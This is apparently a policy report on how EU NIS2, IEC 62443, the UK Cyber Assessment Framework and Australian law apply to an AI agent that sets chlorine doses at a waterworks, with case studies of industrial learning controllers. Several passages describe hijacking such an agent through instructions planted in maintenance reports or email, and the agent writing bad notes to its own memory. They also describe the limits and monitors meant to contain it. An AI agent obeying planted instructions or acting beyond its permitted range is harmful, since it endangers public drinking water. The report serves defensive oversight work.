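Article 21 requires owners to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" to manage risks to the systems they use. It lists ten subjects for these measures, including incident handling, backups, cryptography and staff training.

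Article 21's only reference to an inventory is the phrase "asset management", at the end of an item that also covers staff and access control. It does not mention change management or baselines. The closest item is "security in network and information systems acquisition, development and maintenance".

The owner decides how much security is enough by considering the state of the art, relevant European and international standards, and the cost. It also considers its exposure to risk, its size, and how likely and how severe an incident would be, including the effects on society. An agent that writes chlorine setpoints could do more harm than one that only gives advice, so the owner has to protect it better, even though the directive mentions neither kind of agent. The state of the art also changes without new legislation. CISA's joint guides are voluntary, but a European auditor could reasonably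 treat them as evidence of what careful owners now do.

NIS2 defines a network and information system broadly enough to include the data that devices store and process for their own operation. The owner must therefore protect an agent's instructions and memory from tampering, but Article 21 lets the owner decide whether the agent's own additions to them need approval.

How far these duties extend to bad decisions is debatable. NIS2 covers events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which clearly includes the hijacking of an agent. If an agent keeps chlorine at 0.6 mg/L all summer to save money, the utility could argue that its systems worked as configured and that the problem belongs under the EU's separate drinking water rules. This argument is probably too narrow, because NIS2 takes an "all-hazards approach" that includes system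 failures and human error. A control system that under-treats the water has arguably compromised the integrity of the service, whatever the cause.

### Management liability and incident reports

Article 20 requires the owner's management body, usually its board, to approve the security measures and oversee their implementation. Its members must take training, and they "can be held liable for infringements". If the board approved the measures when the agent only gave advice, it should review them before the agent starts writing setpoints, though it does not have to approve each model update.

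NIS2 requires member states to set a maximum fine for essential entities of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As a last resort, authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive. The directive does not require member states to make managers personally liable to customers who suffer damage. Its duties apply whether an owner maintains its systems itself or pays a supplier to do so.

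Article 23 sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the owner, or considerable damage to other people. The owner must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

Supplying the required information may be harder than meeting the deadlines. The early warning must indicate whether the owner suspects a malicious act, and the final report must give the likely root cause. Suppose water samples show too little chlorine at nine on Monday morning. The logs contain only permitted setpoints from the agent's own account, which could mean a hijacking or a poor decision, and the utility has until nine on Tuesday to state which it suspects. It is much more likely to be able to tell if it has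 kept copies of the agent's inputs, instructions and memory from the previous week. If a supplier holds these records, the utility needs a contract that requires the supplier to provide them within hours.

NIS2 also defines a "near miss", an event that could have compromised a system or service but did not. A field controller's rejection of a 5 mg/L setpoint from the agent arguably qualifies. Owners may report near misses voluntarily, and the authorities could learn about agents from these reports before an accident happens.

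### The stricter regulation for digital providers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turns the ten subjects into detailed requirements. It applies directly, without transposition, but only to the eleven kinds of business named in its first article:

- domain name services and top-level domain registries
- cloud providers, data centres and content delivery networks
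- managed service providers and managed security service providers
- online marketplaces, search engines and social networks
- trust service providers, which support things like electronic signatures.

Power and water utilities are not on this list, so the regulation does not bind them as utilities. It could still apply to a utility with a side business on the list, for example a waterworks that also runs computer systems for its neighbours.

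NIS2 defines a managed service provider as an entity that helps install, manage, operate or maintain a customer's systems, on site or remotely. A company that runs the chlorine agent for the utility plausibly fits this definition. The regulation would then apply to that company but not to the utility.

The table shows the most relevant requirements. The right-hand column is interpretation.

| Subject | What the regulation requires | Effect on a chlorine agent |
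|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Document, monitor and enforce the configuration of hardware, software, services and networks | Instructions and tools need a recorded version |
| Changes | Document software releases, modifications and configuration changes, and test them according to risk | A model update needs a record and probably a test |
| Inventory | Keep a complete, current list of assets and a traceable history of changes to it | The agent needs an entry, in as much detail as the business finds appropriate |
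| Identity | Give each system and each user a unique identity | The agent gets its own identity as a system |
| Supplier connections | Allow them only on request and for a set time | A hosted agent that writes every five minutes all year fits badly |

The change rule is broader than NERC's because it covers any software in operation and any change to the configuration, so rewording an AI agent's goal would count. It is weaker in that it requires businesses to document, test and assess changes but does not expressly require anyone to authorise them.

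An agent's memory is also hard to classify under the regulation. The regulation requires procedures to control changes to network and information systems, which by definition include operating data, but the next clause narrows this to software, hardware and configuration. A sensible supplier would treat a stored flow reading as data and a stored rule such as "avoid 1.2 mg/L" as configuration, but the two may be hard to separate if the software writes both to the same memory file.

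The inventory rule leaves the level of detail to the business. The European Commission suggests nine fields, including an identifier, a responsible owner, a location, the end of the asset's life and the date of its last update or patch. The update date would show that the model had changed, which Singapore's inventory might not, but not what had changed or whether the agent had acquired a new tool.

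Singapore's difficulty with multi-factor authentication largely does not arise under the regulation, which applies that requirement to "users", meaning only natural and legal persons. It deals separately with access by systems such as applications. An agent with a privileged account would still need strong authentication. The rule on testing is also more flexible than Singapore's. Businesses may test security after upgrades they consider significant, and they may decline a security patch if they document why its disadvantages outweigh the benefit.

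### The evidence an auditor would want

ENISA's *Technical Implementation Guidance* (2025) accompanies the regulation. It is not binding, but its examples of evidence make it a useful preview of an audit. For instance, Skadden's *NIS2 Update* (2025) explains that a company should enforce multi-factor authentication on email, remote desktops and other internet-facing systems, and document this with configuration logs, not just a written policy. ENISA also maps its advice to standards such as ISO 27001, so a certified owner can reuse much of its paperwork.

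ENISA wrote the guidance for digital providers, but DLA Piper's *EU ENISA guidelines on compliance with NIS 2 Directive published* (2025) describes it as useful to essential and important entities in general. A water utility that followed the guidance could give an auditor a reasonable explanation of how it interpreted Article 21.

For the chlorine agent, an auditor who worked this way might ask for a log showing that the agent's account could write only one setpoint, the change record for the latest model, and the history of the agent's inventory entry. These records are easy to produce and would prove which agent was running on 14 August and what it was able to do, but not whether it could handle the heat that day. To show that, the utility would have to add its own evidence, such as results from running the latest model on last summer's data.

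ENISA describes the guidance as a "living document" that needs regular review because the standards behind it keep changing. ENISA could therefore add examples of evidence for agents in a new edition without a change to the law.

### What German law adds

Germany transposed NIS2 late. Its law took effect in December 2025, weeks before the European Commission proposed amending the directive, as heise online's *Cybersecurity* pointed out. Section 30 of Germany's BSI Act repeats the ten subjects of Article 21 with few additions. The act requires more of operators of "critical installations", a narrower group. In the water sector, this group has traditionally meant operators supplying about 500,000 people or more.

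If the waterworks is that large, more expensive measures count as proportionate under Section 31, provided the cost is not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. The utility could hardly argue that a separate trip on the dosing pump was too expensive when half a million people drink the water.

Section 31 also requires an attack-detection system that continuously and automatically records and evaluates data from the running plant, which is considerably more specific than what NIS2 requires. As in Singapore, each new model would require a new baseline of normal setpoints. If the detection system could not distinguish an agent's behaviour from an intrusion, the utility would have difficulty complying with German law, even if it could argue that it met the general duty in Article 21.

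These operators must also prove their compliance to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) every three years through audits, inspections or certificates. A supplier that updates the model monthly could release 36 versions in that time, so the utility needs its own checks in between.

The BSI also co-signed the December 2025 principles for AI in OT. A German waterworks that lets a language model make safety decisions would be ignoring advice from the authority that reviews its evidence. The advice is not law, but the waterworks would find it hard to argue that the state of the art differs from it.

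German power grids fall under a separate security catalogue from the Federal Network Agency, which has required a certified management system under ISO/IEC 27001. None of these German rules has a clause on AI agents. An operator in a stricter member state faces firmer requirements for monitoring and proof, but still has to work out for itself whether an agent's growing memory counts as a change.

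### Zones, conduits and security levels

NIS2 directs owners to take international standards into account and gives the ISO/IEC 27000 series as an example, but it does not require IEC 62443. The ISO/IEC 27000 series covers information security in any organisation, so OT owners often add IEC 62443, which covers industrial plants. Part 2-1 of IEC 62443 is for owners, part 2-4 for service providers, parts 3-2 and 3-3 for those who design and assess whole systems, and parts 4-1 and 4-2 for product suppliers.

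Under part 3-2, the owner divides the plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identifies the conduits through which the zones communicate. At the waterworks, the dosing controller and its analyser might form one zone, the SCADA servers a second and the safety trip a third. The agent should have its own zone. At level C, the conduit between that zone and the SCADA zone would carry plant data to the agent and only chlorine setpoints back. A level D agent would need a conduit that carried programming commands to the field controllers, and an engineer reviewing the drawing would probably object to it.

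The owner then gives each zone a target security level. The levels describe the attacker that the zone should withstand:

| Security level | The zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | A deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attack with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

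This scale works less well for an agent than for a server. An attacker may need no knowledge of control systems to plant an instruction in a maintenance report that the agent reads. A level 2 attacker who writes a convincing instruction could then compromise a zone that would resist a level 3 attacker on the network. The scale also does not measure how well the plant would cope with a mistake the agent makes when nobody is attacking.

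### Whether an agent is a software process

In Part 3-3, a user can be a person, a software process or a device. At security level 1, a system must be able to identify people. From level 2, it must also identify software processes and devices, and enforce permissions for all three. From level 3, each process needs a unique identity. Multi-factor authentication applies only to people.

An agent is software that runs as a process, so it literally fits the category. It also fits in practice, because permissions work regardless of how a process reaches its decisions. If the agent's account is allowed to write only the chlorine setpoint, the SCADA server will reject a command to stop the pumps, whether the command results from a bug, a hijacking or a long chain of reasoning.

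An operator who identifies an ordinary software process, such as a data archive that collects readings, also knows roughly what it will do. Identifying an agent shows that it sent a setpoint, but gives the operator much less information about what it will send next or whose wishes it is carrying out. As in the grid control centre, an unauthorised employee could act through the agent without logging in to the control system, so the standard's controls on people would not stop them.

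The category is therefore adequate for identity and permissions but incomplete for accountability. The utility can fix much of this by treating everyone who can instruct the agent as a control system user with a login and a role. The log should then record the person and the instruction version with each write. This is harder if the agent also reads email or documents from outside the utility, because their writers have no accounts.

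Some other requirements in part 3-3 suit agents well. Systems must validate inputs that affect the process, which supports a range check on setpoints. They must also be able to put outputs into a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. At security level 4, the system must support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process; the standard's example is changing a setpoint in a critical process. Dual approval is impractical for an agent that writes every five minutes, so an owner aiming for security level 4 would have to reserve it for large changes or go back to level B.

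### How IEC 62443 handles changes

Part 2-1 requires the owner's security programme to include an inventory, recorded configuration settings and change control. Part 2-4 sets similar requirements for service providers that work on the plant. Because the owner designs the procedure, the owner can classify setpoint writes within an approved range as operation and model updates as changes. The same classification seemed sensible in Singapore, but here the owner does not have to reconcile it with a phrase like "all changes".

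Part 3-3 requires systems to log configuration changes and to be able to detect unauthorised changes to software and stored information. An agent's memory is stored information, so the second requirement would help detect an intruder's edits to it, but not a bad note from the agent itself, because the agent has permission to write there. To catch such notes, the owner would have to write a rule requiring an engineer to review new entries.

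Suppliers can obtain certificates under several parts of the standard, and the choice of part matters for an agent that changes. A product certificate under part 4-2 covers what the assessor examined, so monthly model updates could soon make it out of date. Certification under part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops and maintains its products, including how it tests and releases security updates. This suits frequently updated software better, but a supplier with an excellent development process can still release a model that controls chlorine dosing poorly.

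### The 2026 proposals

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 20 January, would amend NIS2 to simplify it. The proposal mentions that hostile states use AI to scale up and improve their attacks, but it contains nothing on AI that infrastructure owners run. NIS2's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, mention AI as a tool for detecting and preventing attacks. Neither text covers AI that operates a plant.

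Several of the amendments would nevertheless affect owners that use agents. The Commission wants to move small mid-caps, which are slightly larger than medium-sized companies and generally have fewer than 750 employees, from the essential to the important category. The waterworks with 300 employees would probably move, unless its government classed it as essential for other reasons. Its duties would stay the same, but the authorities would be less likely to examine the agent before something went wrong.

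Electricity producers with a total capacity of 1 megawatt or less would drop out of the energy category. This makes sense for a factory with solar panels on the roof. But if one supplier's agent managed 500 installations of 0.9 megawatts each, it would control 450 megawatts for owners who had no duties as electricity producers. NIS2 might still cover the supplier as a managed service provider.

The most important amendment concerns the Commission's implementing regulations, which it can already adopt for sectors such as water and energy. The proposal would require it to assess regularly whether to do so. Where it adopted one, member states "shall not impose any further technical, methodological or sectoral requirements" on the same subjects. A good EU rule on agents would then apply in every member state. But if the Commission adopted a water regulation that did not cover agents, Germany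 could not fill the gap with its own technical requirements.

The proposal would also let owners use a "cyber posture" certificate to demonstrate compliance. Authorities could not then impose further security audits for the requirements the certificate covers, although the owner would remain responsible for compliance. This would save duplicate work for a conventional plant, but it carries a risk where an agent is in use, because the certificate may describe the organisation as it was several model versions ago.

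A separate package from November 2025 would create a single framework for reporting incidents, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* (2026). On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on those rules in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A single online form would save the waterworks some time on that Monday morning, but it would not help the staff determine whether an attacker had taken control of the agent.

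Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* (2026) lists the January proposal as under deliberation. Member states would have 12 months to transpose it after it entered into force, so owners would face no new duties before about the start of 2028, even with a quick agreement.

### Whether an outcome duty is enough

Supporters of the NIS2 approach can argue that it avoids most of the problems in the previous codes. Singapore's owners have to decide whether a setpoint is an "input value", and NERC's list of baseline items leaves out instructions and memory. Article 21 has no such list that could exclude an agent. If an agent's memory poses a risk, the owner must manage that risk, whatever the memory is called. The duty also grows with the risk, so the same sentence can justify light measures at level A and heavy ones at level C. It can also cover new technology without a ten-year wait for a drafting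 team to add a term.

This argument strongly supports the claim that NIS2 already covers agents, but it gives weaker support to the claim that NIS2 handles them well, because judging whether a measure is "appropriate" requires a benchmark. Owners and auditors can agree fairly quickly that a firewall is badly configured because they share decades of practice. Agents in water treatment have no such history. CISA and its partners admit that standards for AI in OT are lacking, so an owner who looks up the state of the art will find principles and very few numbers. Auditors could therefore disagree about how much testing a new model needs before it may set chlorine levels. One might accept a week of simulation while another might expect a full summer at level B, and both could cite Article 21.

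An auditor without clear criteria may also fall back on familiar evidence, such as strong passwords, patched servers and a tidy inventory. These are worth checking, but a badly chosen agent can pass every check. After an accident, a regulator who knows what went wrong may judge the same measures inadequate. The owner bears that uncertainty, and a utility with 60 employees is less able to bear it than a national grid company.

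Part of the objection applies to any young technology, and a fixed checklist written today might be worse than none. An owner can reduce the uncertainty by documenting the risk assessment, limits and tests, and the reasons for choosing them, before the agent goes live. This record counts for more under NIS2 than it would under a checklist. But its value depends on the owner having someone who can write a good assessment and the authority having someone who can tell it from a bad one. Until more specific guidance exists, Article 21 leaves a competent owner free to run a narrow agent, but it restrains an overconfident owner only slightly more.

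### How far an agent could go under NIS2

The verdicts assume that the waterworks follows IEC 62443 and that national law adds no stricter rule. The EU AI Act separately regulates some AI in critical infrastructure and may impose further duties.

| Level | Could an owner run it lawfully? | Would it be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A: advise | Yes | Yes, with protected data and operators who check the advice |
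| B: propose | Yes | Yes, if the operator has time to judge each proposal |
| C: write setpoints | Probably, with a documented risk assessment | For a narrow range, with limits in the field controller and a reviewed memory |
| D: edit control logic | Not expressly forbidden, but hard to defend as "appropriate" | Only if an engineer reviews and loads each edit |

For Level A, the owner needs an inventory entry and has to consider the supplier's vulnerabilities, as Article 21 requires for each direct supplier. Level B adds little to these formal requirements, but the owner should be able to show that the operator's approval is an effective control, because Article 21 also requires procedures for assessing whether security measures work.

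At level C, NIS2 is less demanding for the owner than Singapore's Code because it does not require individual approvals, so the utility does not have to show that a range can replace them. The utility does have to show that the range, the permissions and the fallback are proportionate to the harm the agent could do. A hosted agent is harder to justify than a local one because the supplier's own rules may require it to limit its connections to a set time, and the utility would depend on the supplier for the evidence in an incident report.

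The directive's broad wording protects the public least at level D. Unlike an owner in Singapore, a European owner could in theory write a risk assessment that allows an agent to reprogram controllers. The owner would have to explain why the agent needed to be able to remove the range checks that made level C acceptable. Under the directive, protection then depends on the board being careful enough to refuse approval.

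## Outcome-based codes in the United Kingdom and Australia

Like NIS2, the British and Australian codes let owners choose most of their security measures. British assessors compare an owner's security with 41 published outcomes, while Australian owners write their own risk management programme and report on it to the government every year. An owner in either country can run an AI agent without first settling what counts as a "change", but a British owner may have to show that it can reproduce the agent's decisions.

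### How the Cyber Assessment Framework works

The UK implemented the EU directive that preceded NIS2 through its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require owners to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. Regulators mostly judge those measures with the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's technical authority on cyber security. The current edition, *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, dates from August 2025. The trade press article *NCSC's CAF 4.0*, from teiss, reports that nearly all UK cyber regulators were adopting it.

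The framework has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against cyber attack, detecting security events, and minimising the impact of incidents. The objectives cover 14 principles, which the NCSC divides into 41 "contributing outcomes". Each outcome has a table of indicators of good practice with columns for "not achieved", "achieved" and often "partially achieved". An owner normally fails an outcome if any indicator in the "not achieved" column applies. To pass in full, an owner normally needs every indicator in the "achieved" column, although a compensating measure can replace one. The NCSC wants assessors to use the indicators to inform expert judgement, not as an inflexible checklist.

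The NCSC is not a regulator. Each sector's regulator sets a profile that specifies which outcomes owners must achieve fully, which they need only achieve partially, and which do not apply. The regulator can also add outcomes or interpret existing ones for its sector. The Drinking Water Inspectorate is the regulator for waterworks in England.

An owner can assess itself or have an outside body do it. GovAssure, the government's scheme for its own systems, combines the two. In the fictional example in its *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), independent reviewers go through a ministry's self-assessment outcome by outcome, compare it with the profile, and list risks and recommendations.

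### What version 4.0 requires of automated decisions

Computer Weekly's *NCSC updates CNI Cyber Assessment Framework* reports that version 4.0 of the framework expands coverage of AI-related risk. The two indicators that matter most for an agent use the broader term "automated decision-making technologies", which also covers learning controllers.

The first indicator, under secure design (B4.a), requires the owner to "design and apply appropriate restrictions" on what such technologies can do. The second, under secure configuration (B4.b), requires that "their operation is well understood, and decisions can be replicated". The NCSC's record of changes, *Cyber Assessment Framework V4.0* (2025), shows that the indicator on restrictions is new, while the one on replication was already in version 3.2.

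The new indicator says the restrictions must prevent harm to the "network and information systems" that support the essential service, but it does not mention harm to the service itself. A chlorine setpoint of 0.6 mg/L harms the water without damaging the SCADA server. An assessor would probably still count this as harm, because the framework's purpose is to protect the service, but it would be useful for a sector regulator to confirm that reading.

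Both indicators appear only in the "achieved" column, so a regulator that asks for partial achievement would not test for either. NHS Digital's *Principle B4 system security*, for example, sets "partially achieved" as the expectation for B4.a in health organisations. If that expectation carried over to version 4.0, a hospital could meet the profile without restricting an agent.

Other requirements are harder to avoid. Even partial achievement in risk management requires a risk assessment when the owner introduces "new or emergent technologies", a phrase the NCSC added in version 4.0. Asset management has no partial grade. The owner must list all assets relevant to secure operation "at a suitable level of detail" and keep the list current. An owner that documents only certain types of asset fails, so an inventory that lists the agent's server but not its model could be challenged.

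On configuration, the owner must manage changes "closely and effectively", keep to a secure baseline or the latest known good version, and allow only permitted software. An assessor asks whether the owner has the system under control, and does not have to decide whether each of the agent's 288 daily setpoint writes is a change, because the NCSC does not define the term.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

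On 12 November 2025, the government introduced a bill that would amend the 2018 regulations (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). It is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Compliance Hub (2026) expects it to have little practical effect before about 2028, because ministers must first write secondary legislation.

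The clearest change for a waterworks is in reporting. Its owners would face the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines as under NIS2, and would also have to report incidents that affect a system's security but have not yet disrupted the service. They might therefore have to report a hijacked agent even if operators caught it before chlorine levels fell.

The bill would also require managed service providers to warn affected customers, but only after submitting their own full report. A supplier that hosted the chlorine agent could take the whole 72 hours, during which a hijacked agent could write 864 setpoints. The utility should ask for much faster notice in its contract.

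The basic duty to take appropriate measures would remain, and none of the reported changes sets a rule for agents that owners run. But the government tabled an amendment on AI on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its aim is to find out how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. On that reading, it would apply to the company that developed the agent's model, not to the utility's decision to let the agent set chlorine levels.

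### The chlorine agent under the UK framework

If the Drinking Water Inspectorate's profile required full achievement of the relevant outcomes, a utility with a level C agent might assemble the evidence in the table below. The right-hand column is interpretation.

| CAF outcome | What "achieved" requires | What the utility could show |
|---|---|---|
| A2.c: assurance | Confidence in security that a third party can verify | An outside engineer's report on the agent and its limits |
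| A3.a: asset management | A complete, current inventory with a person responsible for each asset | An entry with the model version, instructions, tools and memory |
| B2.a: identity | Access for as few users and systems as necessary, with a review every six months | An account that can write one setpoint |
| B4.a: secure design | Restrictions on automated decisions and protection against malicious content in inputs | Tests in which the field controller rejected 5 mg/L and the agent ignored planted instructions |
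| B4.b: secure configuration | Documented changes and decisions that the owner can replicate | The change record, and reruns of logged decisions |
| C1.f: normal behaviour | Knowledge of what is abnormal, updated as systems change | The agent's usual setpoints at each water temperature |

Replication is the hardest of these, although a conventional controller passes easily. To replicate an agent's decisions, the utility would have to save everything the model received before each one, along with the model version and the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. This is feasible on the utility's own computers, but small differences in how the hardware does its calculations can still change a result. A supplier that hosts the model may not offer a seed, or may have retired the version that made the decision.

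The NCSC does not specify how closely a rerun must match the original result. If the agent chose 0.90 mg/L and ten reruns give values between 0.88 and 0.92, an engineer would probably be satisfied, but a strict assessor might insist on 0.90 every time. The term "well understood" is even vaguer. The utility can explain the agent's inputs, limits and usual behaviour, but not how the model's weights produced 0.90. Its best argument is that the range check is a compensating measure, which holds only if every permitted value is safe all year. A learning controller with fixed weights and no randomness would meet the replication test far more easily.

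The utility would not need the regulator's approval under the framework to install a new model. However, software updates with "little to no testing" count as a failure, and the owner must update its risk assessment when systems change. The utility could run the new model on last August's readings, compare its choices with the old model's, and keep the agent at level B until an engineer had explained the differences. Two good years with the old model would not be enough, because the NCSC also treats assurance based on an absence of known problems as a failure. An assessor might not see this work until the next assessment, and the utility could have replaced the model again by then.

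### Australia's risk management programme

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 starts from hazards rather than a common list of outcomes. It applies to water utilities with at least 100,000 connections. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), part of the Department of Home Affairs, administers it. Part 2A requires certain owners to adopt, maintain and comply with a written programme, according to CISC's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program*.

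The owner must identify every hazard that poses a material risk of a "relevant impact" on its infrastructure, broadly, harm to its availability, integrity, reliability or confidential information. Infrastructure Magazine's *The new rules of cyber security risk management program now required* says the owner must then minimise or eliminate that risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The law firm HWL Ebsworth lists four groups of hazards: cyber and information security, personnel, supply chain, and physical security and natural hazards.

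The owner must submit a report, approved by its board if it has one, within 90 days after each financial year ends on 30 June. The report covers whether the programme is up to date and how well it dealt with any hazard that had a significant impact. The security company Thales (2025) advises that directors need an accurate account of compliance, recent incidents and the maturity of the owner's security before they attest to the programme. If a utility uses an agent, that account should include the agent's level of authority and any of its setpoints that the field controller rejected.

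Australian rules registered on 9 June 2026 added stricter requirements for nine classes of infrastructure (Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues, *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules*, 2026). Gilbert + Tobin's *Strengthening critical infrastructure resilience* (2026) described the draft rules as introducing "more prescriptive obligations" for high-risk infrastructure. HWL Ebsworth reports grace periods of 12 to 24 months, so the stricter requirements will start to bind owners between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

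### What Australian officials advise on AI

CISC's factsheet *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025) sets out how AI fits into these programmes. Owners have "broad discretion" in how they manage hazards, but CISC strongly encourages them to consider AI-specific frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's. Owners should assess the risks throughout an AI product's life, log its inputs and outputs, and know its normal behaviour well enough to spot anomalies. They must also report cyber incidents with a relevant or significant impact, including those that involve AI.

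CISC tells owners to "avoid reliance on AI output data for critical systems" and to ensure that a human oversees any decision that AI informs. Both pieces of advice apply directly to level C. An agent that sets chlorine levels without approval is hard to reconcile with the first, but the utility could answer that the plant does not rely on the agent, because the dosing loop returns to 1.0 mg/L if the agent stops. The utility could meet the second if an operator watched the setpoints and could overrule them, since oversight does not require approving each value. The factsheet is general information, not law, but a utility that departed from it would need to record a good reason.

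The factsheet does not cover AI agents specifically. The May 2026 joint guidance on agents, which Australia led, does not set out what owners of agents should put in their programmes. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, the policy organisation Good Ancestors asked for guidance on AI-specific material risks.

### The chlorine agent in an Australian programme

The utility would first describe the hazard, for example that the agent sets the chlorine dose too low because it makes a mistake, is hijacked or receives a faulty update. The Act is easier to apply here than the UK indicator on restrictions because the hazard only has to affect the water system, not damage a computer. The utility could hardly call the risk immaterial when so many people drink the water.

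The utility would then have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. A range check in the field controller costs little and clearly meets that standard, as does an alarm from an analyser that the agent cannot influence. Hosting the model locally would cost more, and CISC only asks owners to weigh it against a hosted service. The utility could also eliminate the hazard by not using the agent, though its electricity bill might be higher. It should therefore explain in its programme what the agent achieves that a conventional controller cannot.

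The evidence would be this assessment, the test results, the logs and a plan for running the plant without the agent. The utility judges this evidence first, and its board approves the annual report. CISC may examine the programme later, but the utility normally keeps the programme, so the report may be all that officials see in an uneventful year.

A model update does not require a new approval from CISC, but the Act requires the owner to keep its programme up to date. If the programme named a particular model, every update would make it inaccurate. The utility would do better to describe the tests that any new model must pass and file the results separately. With monthly updates, the board would approve one annual report covering twelve models, most of which the utility would already have replaced. The board could ask to hear sooner about any update that failed a test or widened the agent's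 range.

### What owners gain and lose

Neither code prevents a utility from running a narrow level C agent, and under both a utility gets credit for the protections that matter most. A competent assessor would rate a utility poorly if it had flawless change tickets but had not tested its range check. Outcome-based codes are also quick to revise. Version 4.0 of the CAF appeared 16 months after its predecessor, while NERC's rules for virtual machines took about ten years to reach approval. However, the NCSC can publish without an industry vote, and regulators need time to adopt new versions. Local Digital planned to move councils to version 4.0 only from September 2026, according to its *Answers to your questions about the CAF for local government*.

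Judging an agent by its results is hard because the worst results are rare. A summer of good water samples is evidence that the agent handles ordinary days, but it is little evidence of how the agent would respond to a planted instruction. Assessors therefore also have to judge tests, limits and procedures, and they can disagree about these just as auditors can under NIS2. The utility might buy an agent and run it for a year before learning that its assessor expected the agent to produce identical results when rerun.

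Agents also make it harder to compare owners. According to GovAssure's *Introduction to the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF)*, the UK government adopted the CAF partly to assess its security "in a consistent and comparable way". This is plausible for familiar controls under the same profile. But two utilities using agents could both score "achieved" for secure configuration even if one reproduces every decision exactly and the other's assessor accepted a range check instead. Australian programmes are even harder to compare because each owner decides which hazards are material. One utility might list a faulty model update while another with the same agent does not.

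Reviewers in both countries have asked for firmer rules, though not because of AI agents. Jill Slay's *Independent Review of the SOCI Act* (2026) describes Australia's stricter rules as a positive step beyond "principles-based risk awareness". An article on Mondaq quotes the review's criticism of the Act's "weak enforcement posture", which is a serious weakness in a system where owners assess themselves. In the UK, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee warned in November 2026 that the bill fell short of introducing the necessary security standards. The committee also urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the requirements. To oversee agents, regulators would need staff who can judge whether a rerun at 0.88 mg/L is close enough.

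## How learning controllers and AI agents behave in operation

Under the British and Australian codes, someone has to judge whether an AI system will stay within its limits, and that judgement needs evidence from systems that have controlled physical processes. Learning controllers have run real cooling plants and chemical equipment for months at a time. Much of the evidence on agents built on language models comes from programming and cybersecurity tests, which measure how often agents break rules but not how well they would run a waterworks.

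### A chemical plant in Japan

In early 2022, a learning controller ran a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the controller, reported the trial. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The controller set the valves to keep the liquid at a suitable level and to draw as much of the column's heat as possible from waste heat.

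Experienced operators had set the valves by hand because rain or snow could suddenly upset the column, and conventional controllers could not handle this. The learning controller took over this job, so it acted on the process more directly than the chlorine agent, which writes setpoints at level C.

The companies used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They introduced the controller in stages:

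1. The controller learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data.
2. Engineers checked its choices against past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong.
3. It received live readings, and experienced operators judged its instructions.
4. It took over the valves. The plant's interlocks and other safety functions stayed in place, and staff had a plan for an AI malfunction.

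According to Yokogawa, staff basically only had to monitor the column, and everything it produced was good enough to sell.

Thirty-five days without a failure is limited evidence that a controller is reliable. If the risk of failure were the same each day and independent of other days, a controller that failed on 8% of days would have about a 5% chance of completing all 35 without a failure. For a full year, the failure rate that gives the same 5% chance is about 0.8% of days, or three days a year. The trial showed that the controller could do the job, but the plant still needed its interlocks for failures too rare to appear in five weeks.

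The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and had lasted almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) reported on it again. The controller had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, then adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials both had an interest in a good result, and they compared the controller with human operators, not with another automatic system.

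The same control model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. This is the most useful result for a security code, because the owner could record one version and the evidence from January still applied to the controller running in August. If the controller failed, operators would have to take over, but they will gradually get worse at setting the valves because they no longer do it every day.

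### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had put a learning controller in charge of real equipment some years earlier. In 2016 it gave data centre operators a system that recommended cooling settings. The operators learned some useful practices from it but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, which is also the weakness of level B at the waterworks. Google responded by moving to direct control (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

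Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It chose the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that met its safety limits. The AI ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

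Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- the double check of each action
- the removal of actions in which the AI had low confidence
- constant communication between the cloud and the plant
- continuous monitoring for broken limits
- an automatic switch to a neutral state if the AI broke one
- a smooth handover, to avoid sudden changes
- conventional rules as a backup
- an operator's power to override the AI at any time.

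Only the confidence check depends on the AI's own judgement. Most of the other checks would work just as well with a different controller, including a worse one.

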